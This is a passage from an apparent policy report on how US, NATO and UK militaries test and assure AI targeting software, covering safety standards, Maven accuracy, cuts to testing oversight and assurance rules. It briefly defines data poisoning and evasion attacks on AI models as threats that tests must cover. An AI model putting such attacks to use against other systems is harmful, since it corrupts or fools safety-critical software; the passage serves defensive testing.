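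This overstates the problem for tests on stored images, because a computer can run thousands of them in minutes. The problem is much more serious for trials that need aircraft, real sensors and crews. Stored images lose their value as a test if developers tune each new version until it does well on them. Testers could carry over old results when an update is small, but they would need a reason to think the results still apply, because retraining a model to recognise one new vehicle can change how it handles others.

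### The US military safety standard

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for preventing unintentional death, injury and damage. The current version is Change 1 of 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the change was meant to add the protection of civilians. Hales does not list any changes to the software tables, so the 2012 tables appear to still apply.

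Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be:

- *Catastrophic*: death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical*: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- *Marginal*: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
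- *Negligible*: anything less.

For hardware, they combine this rating with the probability of the accident. The lowest probability level for a hazard that hasn't been eliminated is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Demonstrating a probability that low with 95 percent confidence would take about three million trials without a failure, so engineers normally rely on other evidence, such as failure records for similar parts.

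The Department of Defense does not rely on this method for software because it holds that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead assess how much control the software has. They combine that assessment with the severity rating to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, shown in the four right-hand columns.

| Software control category | Meaning | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
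|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no planned way to detect a problem and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
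| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work, which the standard calls the level of rigor:

- *Index 1*: analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.
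- *Index 2*: the same without the code analysis.
- *Index 3*: analyse only the requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests.
- *Index 4*: run safety tests.
- *Index 5*: no safety work.

A programme can skip this work, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. The programme manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. For high and serious risks, a user representative must also agree. The standard therefore allows a force to field poorly examined software, but leaves a record of who accepted the risk.

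### One targeting function in the matrix

Engineers begin with a particular hazard, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association. Suppose recognition software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and a munition strikes it. People could die unintentionally, so the severity is catastrophic. The control category depends on what surrounds the software:

- The munition has no radio link and attacks by itself. The software is in category 1 and gets index 1, so engineers must analyse everything down to the code.
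- An operator watches and has time to abort through an independent safeguard. The software moves to category 2, but the index is still 1. For errors that can kill, an abort button does not reduce the required work.
- The software only marks the launcher on a map, and several independent checks follow before anyone fires. This is category 3 and index 2, so the code analysis drops out.

The safety standard defines "autonomous" by whether anything can step in before harm occurs, whereas Directive 3000.09 defines it by who selects the target. A munition that picks its own target under close supervision can be autonomous under the directive and semi-autonomous under the standard.

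Classifying software that only marks a map as "influential" (category 4) would lower the index to 3 and remove the design analysis as well. A programme office might argue for this, but the argument looks weak, because category 4 is for "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term only for marginal and negligible accidents. However, the matrix includes a cell for influential software with catastrophic consequences, so the standard does not entirely rule it out.

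Category 3 is weakened if an analyst and an approving officer look at the same picture, with the same box drawn around the bus, because their checks are then hardly independent.

### Where learned software does not fit

Code analysis, the most demanding task in the standard, reveals little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes mainly from numbers set in training, often millions of them, rather than from instructions an engineer can read. The standard's definition of software includes data, so it covers these numbers, but it does not explain how to analyse them. Written requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can fully specify what a launcher looks like. The training images supply much of that specification, so a gap in the images is a missing requirement that a reviewer will not see in the documents.

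Pentagon staff have known this for years. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of the next version, 882F. The letter acknowledges that software hazard analysis had rested on "the premise of deterministic software" and calls the current guidance on AI "woefully lacking". A fixed image recogniser's answer to one image is a poor guide to its answer to a slightly different one. "Deterministic" doesn't quite describe this problem, because the recogniser normally gives the same answer to the same image. Language models often add real randomness as well.

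Safeguards that look for faults may also miss the error, because every component may be working as built when a recogniser misidentifies a bus as a launcher. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from a US Army safety office, recommends system-theoretic process analysis for such cases. Analysts using this method look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if nothing has failed. They might ask what happens if the software nominates a target correctly but two minutes late, after a bus has pulled up beside it. Mutuel does not consider the method a complete solution.

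Learned software should be easier to assess in one respect, because testers can measure how often it fails. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) criticises the standard for treating hardware and software by incompatible methods, which leaves no common measure of their safety. Counting a target recogniser's errors on thousands of labelled images gives testers the kind of number the standard lacks. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, already states in slides from 2021 that expectations for learned code, unlike those for traditional code, need to define a likelihood of success. A new version of the standard could require such a figure alongside the matrix, as long as it also required testers to state where the images came from.

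That new version has been slow to arrive. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and described plans for 882F and then 882G. Meanwhile, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) cites work by civilian researchers who adapted MIL-STD-882E to language models, with new severity categories for the harms these models can cause.

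### Measured accuracy of target recognition

The best-known public result comes from a US Air Force experiment with a targeting AI, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the AI first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. In the second case, its accuracy was about 25 percent, but its confidence was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

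The 90 percent was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, not a score from an earlier test. The false confidence is arguably worse than the low accuracy. A crew could use a program that often reports low confidence by checking the doubtful cases, but they can't tell which cases to check if wrong answers look as certain as right ones. The experiment changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it does not show which change caused the poor result. Military Times described it in 2026 as a result "in real conditions", which goes further than Defense One's account of a test of an experimental program.

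More figures exist for Maven, the Pentagon's project to find military objects in drone and satellite images, which began in 2017:

- A week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.
- In tests reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere.

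The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that Maven got worse. The drop outside deserts is a failure of robustness, which developers can sometimes repair. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. At the time, the corps was developing and testing the Maven software in 90-day cycles. This is a good way to fix problems, but it depends on users noticing them.

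A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed targets from false alarms. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are missile launchers. Software that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles will flag nine launchers and about 100 harmless vehicles. Only about one flag in 12 is correct, even though the software classifies almost 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly. The public reports on Maven do not separate the two kinds of error.

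The Pentagon does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for its current version of Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. If 1 percent of those targets had been misidentified and human reviewers had missed the errors, at least ten strikes would have hit the wrong target that day.

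## Independent and realistic testing in the US system

Developers mostly test a system in the conditions they designed it for, so they can easily miss failures like the one in the Air Force's experimental targeting AI. For its largest weapon programmes, the United States therefore requires another round of tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions and someone outside the programme judges the results.

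### What makes a test operational and independent

Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". The Pentagon uses the term "developmental testing" for the earlier tests that check equipment against its specification.

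Suppose the Army wants a drone that recognises missile launchers. In a developmental test, the manufacturer's engineers might fly it over a launcher parked in the open and check the label on the screen. In an operational test, a regular crew would fly it, using the same radios and training that other units will get. Another unit would play the enemy, hiding its launchers under nets, setting out decoys and jamming the drone's link. The drone could fail this test even if its software meets the specification, for example because the crew misreads the display.

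Programme managers have to deliver on time and within budget, which gives them a reason to prefer easy tests. Each service therefore has a test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, outside its programme offices. These agencies run the operational trials, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is a check from outside the services. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the Director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense.

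The Director has the most power over "major defense acquisition programs", the legal term for the most expensive ones. Operational testing of a weapon in one of these programs cannot start until the Director approves the test plan in writing. The service cannot go beyond a small first production run until initial operational testing is complete. The Director then reports to the Secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

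The Director has no veto, however. The Secretary can buy a weapon after a bad report. Troops can also use the first batch before testing ends, although the Director must then report early.

The law also bars a contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests of their own product, except in roles they would fill in combat. If the Army plans for the supplier's engineers to retrain the drone's software at the front, those engineers could probably take part in the test.

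Congress limits the Director to an advisory role in developmental testing so that the Director does not judge a design the office helped to shape. As a result, operational testers may arrive late. This is a particular problem for learned software, because many of its faults come from developers' early choices about training data.

### The rules written for AI

Two Department of Defense documents adapt this system to AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which comes earlier. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what staff must do, while guidebooks give detailed advice on how to do it.

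The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced either document. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's university for acquisition staff, lists the guidebook in February 2025 and no successor through April 2026. In a paper from that April, a naval officer still treats the manual as current. However, a January 2026 memorandum ordered the department's AI chief to bring all existing AI guidance into line with a new strategy, so revisions would not be surprising.

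The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "launcher" or "bus". It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. This is a large gap because the guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning. The Pentagon's general rules on operational testing still apply to the excluded systems, but testers have no AI-specific procedures for them.

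The gap matters more now than when the manual came out. In its January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set out to give three million staff access to leading AI models and to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such agents would probably rely on language models, which the manual leaves out. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

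The guidebook's most useful advice is about worst cases. Testers usually choose a set of conditions, such as three altitudes in four kinds of weather, and estimate performance between them. This works well for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes gradually and engineers know the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting where a learned recogniser will fail. For example, it might find launchers from 500 and 1,000 metres but miss them from 700.

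The Department of Defense advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can find the worst cases with an automated search that uses each result to choose the next trial. The available search tools require an accredited simulation, so they may miss failures caused by something the simulation doesn't include.

### One drone from requirement to fielding

This example assumes that the launcher-finding drone is a major programme. The drone does not need senior review under Directive 3000.09 because an operator selects every target.

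The first piece of evidence is a testable requirement, such as "find 90 percent of launchers in daylight, with no more than one false alarm per flight" rather than "recognise launchers reliably". The guidebook calls for testers to be involved at this point because they can warn the Army if it has no affordable way to check a requirement.

Testers need the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters, and the manual tells them to work with the programme manager to write this access into the contract. If the Army leaves it out, the supplier may treat the material as a trade secret, and testers then cannot tell whether their images resemble the ones the software was trained on.

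The programme then writes a test strategy. It must contain a data card, a short document on where the data came from, and a model card, a short document on what the model can and cannot do. It must also include accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's "launcher" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real launchers that it finds. In the earlier example of ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the software had high recall but poor precision.

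Engineers and testers divide the images into four sets:

- *Training*: the images from which the software learns. Testers may not use them to judge operational performance.
- *Validation*: similar images that developers use to adjust the model's settings.
- *Test*: images that developers and testers share, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- *Independent test*: images that developers never see. They must include unfamiliar conditions, such as snow if the training images came from a desert, and allow for faulty input, such as a dirty lens.

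The independent test set is probably the manual's most important safeguard, because developers cannot tune the software to images they have never seen. It becomes less effective after each round of testing, since developers will ask which images the software got wrong. The Department of Defense wants the set to grow over time, which helps if the new images differ substantially from the old ones.

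Developmental tests then supply the average and worst-case results. Engineers also have to put the model on the drone's computer, which may be too small for the original version, so they may need to compress it. The manual tells testers to consider whether compression has changed the model's behaviour, so good scores from a laboratory server are not enough.

The operational test evaluates the crew as well as the software. Testers check whether users can predict and interpret the drone's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For example, testers could make the software label a bus as a launcher and count how many crews notice before approving a strike. If few do, the operator's approval is a weak safeguard.

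Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning and evasion. In data poisoning, an enemy corrupts the data the model learns from. In evasion, the enemy presents something designed to fool the model, such as a camouflage pattern. After testing, the Director reports and the Pentagon decides whether to begin full production.

The drone's first winter in service may well look different from anything in its training images. The manual requires a monitoring plan, and the programme manager has to write criteria for when changes require more testing. A new camera, a retrained model or a move to the Arctic would be sensible triggers. The manual sets no common threshold, though, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to set a high one.

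Testers must also support safeguards, such as returning to an earlier version of the software, and make it possible to detect "data drift" quickly. Data drift means that the drone's input has come to differ from what it was trained on. It is only a warning that the drone may have become less reliable. A monitor can detect that the ground has turned white, but someone has to check real vehicles to find out whether the drone still recognises launchers.

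### Fewer people to check the tests

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It counted authorised civilian posts by unit:

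| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

It is uncertain how many civilian posts the testing office had before the cut. The letter from Senator Warren's office cites another page of the same audit, which gives a fall from 126 posts to 30, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports a cut of nearly 100. The testing office therefore lost either 66 or 76 percent of its civilian posts, and had regained 15 by January. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, but land warfare, which would probably handle the Army's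 drone, had five posts instead of 19.

The number of programmes under the Director's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The auditors mention several reasons, so the staff cut may explain only part of the drop. Even with fewer programmes, there were almost six for each of the 30 posts, up from two or three before.

Staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They have an obvious interest in a larger office, but the audit also documents problems that do not depend on their opinion, such as a work stoppage on a support contract that disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO describes a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, which does not mean that any weapon already has.

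Hegseth estimated in his order that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services' own agencies still run the trials, so the cut mainly weakens the outside check on them. But the letter also refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities. Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the duties set by law.

The small size of the office matters most for weapons outside the "major" category. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track for prototyping or fielding equipment within about five years. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the Director's list in February 2026. Staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. If the Army bought its drone this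 way, the chance that the Director's office oversaw the tests would be perhaps one in seven.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter notes that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation, as *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes. The passage of law they quote requires an unclassified version of the report for Congress but does not mention a website. The watchdog group POGO has put copies of the old reports online.

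### Testing among the "blockers"

The January 2026 memorandum calls on the department to "eliminate blockers", and its list includes "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts testing rules among the obstacles, though the sentence could also mean removing whatever slows tests down, such as a shortage of test ranges.

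The memorandum also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. This makes the legal source of each testing duty important:

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production of a major programme | Statute | No |
| The Director's approval of that test plan | Statute | No |
| Test images that developers never see | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
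| Evaluation of how crews and software work together | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
| Monitoring and retesting after fielding | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
| A separate search for worst-case failures | Guidebook | It is only advice |

Almost every requirement specific to AI can therefore be waived. A programme could meet the statute with a realistic field trial and still skip the independent images. The manual lets the Director approve exceptions for programmes on the oversight list, and the memorandum does not specify whose decision stands if the board and the Director disagree. It also does not require the board to publish its waivers.

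The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board. The Under Secretary's office also oversees developmental testing and issued the guidebook, so one part of the Pentagon is responsible both for good testing and for removing delays. This could work well if its testers can point out which rules are useless, but it could also leave them arguing against their superior's main priority.

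The Pentagon still issues test requirements. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires the department's components to verify that each AI capability meets performance benchmarks before deploying it, and to monitor those benchmarks during use. This testing is not independent, because the component that wants the software also verifies it.

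### Learning from use

The Department of War has a serious argument for fielding AI sooner. Its memorandum calls for getting feedback from operators "within days not years" and sending updates faster than an enemy can adapt. A drone that spends two years in testing may be ready for jamming methods the enemy has already abandoned. Meanwhile, troops have to use their older equipment, which may be worse. Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

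Users also put systems in situations that testers would never think of. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, had over 800,000 users within about a month of its launch. No test team could invent as many different tasks as that many users do. Users can also find weaknesses, as soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did when they found that Maven did worse in changing weather.

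But users can report only the errors they notice. A crew will probably notice a drone crash but may never learn that the drone flew past three hidden launchers, and after a strike on the wrong vehicle the wreckage can be hard to identify. The memorandum also bases future funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor measure of reliability, since people may like a tool that quickly gives answers that sound certain but are wrong.

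Testing can also be sped up without weakening it. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds and asking users for continual feedback. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. According to the senator's letter, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, suggests adapting test safety policies to uncrewed systems, because a failure puts people at less risk than with crewed vehicles. This seems right for an unarmed drone over an empty range, where a crash may destroy only the drone. It applies less to a drone carrying a live warhead. CNAS also favours revising performance measures during a project, because technical scores may not reflect success in operations. For instance, a better recognition system may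 not help crews already overwhelmed with alerts.

The case for speed is strongest for tools whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, such as software that drafts routine letters, and much weaker for a drone that can kill the wrong people. Cutting the Director's staff does little by itself to speed things up, because the law still requires the Director to approve test plans for major programmes, and a smaller staff may take longer to read them.

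### No common standard of evidence

Even thorough testing in one service may not help another. Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, that each service decides for itself which statistical methods, sample sizes and attack scenarios are good enough. If the Air Force approves software that predicts engine faults, the Navy does not have to look at the results before testing it for ship turbines. The Navy would still need some new tests, since salt air and different engines change the data, but it could build on the Air Force's results.

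Courtney also finds that security approval for new software routinely takes three to six months, longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models. The Barrier Removal Board deals with such delays only case by case. Courtney proposes a standing system with three levels: automated checks within 72 hours for low-risk office tools, a 15-day review for support tools that another service has already approved, and full testing for weapons and targeting. This is more sensible than a general waiver power, though much would depend on who assigns the levels, because a tool that summarizes intelligence might be classed as a support tool and then used to choose targets.

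Courtney's criticism that security testing is separate from operational testing is partly right. Courtney gives the manual too little credit for requiring poisoning and evasion attacks in live-fire tests. But the manual does not make such attacks a fixed stage in testing the model itself, so a programme may discover a weakness only after engineers have built the model into a weapon.

The White House's June 2026 order for standard testing methods could address some of these differences. No methods had been published by early December, two months after the 120-day deadline in October, though the agencies may have submitted them for review. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a plan for computing facilities, including an AI test range, was due by the same deadline.

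Congress has set a separate, slower schedule. According to Courtney, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a team from across the department to produce a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, including performance standards and test procedures. At a rate of one new model every 30 days, the Pentagon could adopt about eight more between the October deadline and June 2027.

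## Assurance before use: the NATO principles and the British rules

The American services do not always accept each other's test results, and the problem is harder among NATO's 32 member countries. A Dutch commander at a NATO headquarters may receive a list of targets from another country's software and would want to know who checked the software and what they checked it for. NATO has responded with shared principles. Britain has gone further and made named officials responsible for assurance, which means confidence justified by evidence.

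### The six principles

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed itself and its members to six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every type of AI application they develop or consider deploying:

- *Lawfulness*: applications comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply.
- *Responsibility and accountability*: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility applies.
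- *Explainability and traceability*: applications are appropriately understandable and transparent, and NATO or its members have ways to verify and validate them.
- *Reliability*: applications have "explicit, well-defined use cases". NATO or its members test and assure their safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout their life, including through established certification procedures.
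- *Governability*: people develop and use applications according to their intended functions. Applications allow appropriate human-machine interaction and the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences. If a system shows unintended behaviour, it must be possible to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation".
- *Bias mitigation*: NATO and its members take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

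NATO kept all six principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, and its plan for autonomous systems applies them to any such system that uses AI.

NATO's principles of reliability and governability closely resemble two of the Pentagon's five ethical principles, but with important differences. The Pentagon tests for safety, security and effectiveness, while NATO replaces effectiveness with robustness and adds certification. NATO's wording is slightly awkward, because robustness is partly about performance outside the intended conditions, and NATO promises testing only within the defined uses. A tester could avoid this problem by defining the use broadly, for example as "finding vehicles in any European weather".

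The Pentagon's governability principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's version lists these only as examples of steps that people might take, so a member could arguably comply by switching a drone to a slower, more cautious mode. NATO's wording is looser, but it suits a munition beyond radio range better than requiring a shut-off that operators could not trigger.

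### What NATO can require

NATO calls the principles a "baseline for Allies" and states that they do not supersede existing national or international obligations. The published strategy gives NATO no power to inspect a member's drone, order a test or withdraw a system from use. A government that ignored the principles would face embarrassment among its allies, but NATO could do little to enforce them.

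NATO has much more control over the systems it buys for its own headquarters. In its 2021 strategy, it promised to conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. This is one of the few commitments in the strategy that an outsider could check, if NATO published the assessments.

### A certification standard without a published text

NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice. On 7 February 2023 the board began work on a "user-friendly" certification standard (NATO, 2023), which companies and institutions would use to make sure that new AI and data projects complied with international law and the alliance's values. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the completion date.

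The board missed that date. In slides from May 2024, NATO (2024) listed building trust with the public, innovators and military users among the board's aims. In its revised strategy two months later, NATO aimed only for a "baseline recommendation" of best practice in testing and certification. The UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development in November 2024. Almost three years after the deadline, NATO does not appear to have published it. A recommendation would be a poor substitute for the standard, because it would give little basis for failing a product.

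NATO's plans for alliance-wide testing have also advanced slowly. In 2021, the alliance planned for AI test centres to develop best practices under DIANA, its accelerator for defence technology. By 2024, the goal was "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape that would use test centres affiliated with DIANA. NATO acknowledged that it still needed to know more about which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies existed. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance had released only a summary of the plan, with few details.

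### Maven as a test of the principles

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system is a version of the software that US forces use to find and strike targets. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), it supports intelligence, targeting and planning using tools that include large language models. The agency took six months from outlining the requirement to buying the system, and expected staff to start using it within 30 days of the announcement on 14 April.

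The agency promised that commanders could use the AI "safely and securely" but did not mention the six principles, the review board, a risk assessment or any test results. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies had agreed to buy the system without a competition, and that it was already "active and proven" in nine member countries.

Maven's use in nine countries is some evidence of quality, since it shows that the software runs and that several armed forces find it worth having. But it does not show how often Maven is wrong, and a country that uses it to plan convoys has learned little about how well it finds missile launchers. The American system reportedly becomes less accurate outside deserts, which would matter in northern Europe if NATO's version has the same weakness.

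Maven was already running at two headquarters when Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO commander, told Janes that its users were "at the foothills of understanding" what it could do for them. Such uncertainty may be normal for new software, but it is hard to reconcile with a principle that calls for explicit, well-defined uses. Morley also wanted clear constraints on the use of AI in decisions. Training continued after the purchase. In August 2025, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, described a course for selected staff who would bring Maven into the exercises they run.

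The governability principle concerns whether NATO's own staff can disengage a part of Maven that does not behave as intended, for instance by turning off a model that proposes targets while keeping the map. NATO has not explained publicly how they would do so. Public debate has mostly concerned whether Palantir or the US government could turn Maven off. Seyfferth (2026), in *Palantir versichert Europa*, reports Palantir's assurance that neither can, which may reassure a member that fears losing Maven in a crisis. The article adds that the German armed forces do without the software.

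Speed alone does not prove that NATO skipped the checks. An analyst quoted in *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, called six months "insane by defence standards", but also noted that software that takes years to buy and certify is usually out of date on arrival. NATO may have carried out a classified assessment. It has since created a Task Force Maven, whose director, Colonel Arnel David, was interviewed in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in November 2026, so the person in charge is publicly known. Still, there is very little public evidence that NATO applied its principles to Maven.

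### Who answers for AI in the British forces

Joint Service Publication 936 gives these ideas much more administrative force. The UK Ministry of Defence issued the current version, 1.1, in November 2024 and promised to review it at least every two years. The review was due in November 2026, but no new version had appeared by early December. The directive covers AI from drone image recognition to language models used in personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk use of ordinary office tools.

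Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to report problems upwards. They do not test or certify AI systems. Each organisation's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance backed by auditable evidence. The statement covers a whole organisation, so the Army's could be accurate even if one of its systems were badly tested.

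The ministry decides who must approve a particular use of AI by rating its ethical risk, which combines impact and likelihood:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

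Teams must rate a system by its "residual" risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. This avoids sending every well-protected system to ministers, but it also means that a team's confidence in its own safeguards affects who reviews them. Suppose software that proposes targets would be a critical risk by itself. The team counts an operator's check as a safeguard, lowers the rating to moderate and keeps the decision inside the Army. If busy operators approve almost everything, the check removes little risk, and the decision should have been made outside the Army. The American safety standard is stricter here, because adding an abort button does not reduce the work the standard requires for errors that can kill.

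As a partial remedy, the ministry says AI that contributes to the use of force, and any novel or contentious application, merits "special attention". Teams must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk warrants top-level ownership, so referral still depends on someone rating the risk correctly.

### Evidence throughout a system's life

The UK Ministry of Defence wants evidence from the start of a project until its end:

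- *Planning*: the team assesses ethical risks and hazards. For a major risk or above, it should also record why AI is better than existing technology.
- *Data*: the team documents where the data came from and keeps training, test and verification data separate. A separate team uses the verification data.
- *Before use*: testers examine the AI across its "operational design domain", the conditions it is built for, including the edges. They must also show that it behaves safely outside them.
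- *In service*: users monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings. After an update, testers check old abilities as well as new ones.
- *Withdrawal*: if a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the users must take it out of service until the appropriate level has reviewed it.

Suppliers' products must inspire as much confidence as the ministry's own. A supplier that builds on someone else's model must give "compelling arguments" that doing so has not undermined confidence in the result. If Britain uses foreign AI, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. It is unclear how this applies to a British officer posted to a NATO headquarters that uses Maven. On a strict reading, someone in London should hold a statement on Maven, though the ministry does not appear to have published one.

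The directive requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon" it, but provides no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk decide whether the evidence is adequate. Where AI replaces an older method, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. It can then try to show that the AI is at least as good as the older method, which gives the project something close to a minimum standard.

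The ministry also accepts that a particular output of a neural network may be impossible to explain, so it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. If a system is so hard to assure that a given use would be too risky, the ministry must not adopt AI for that use.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

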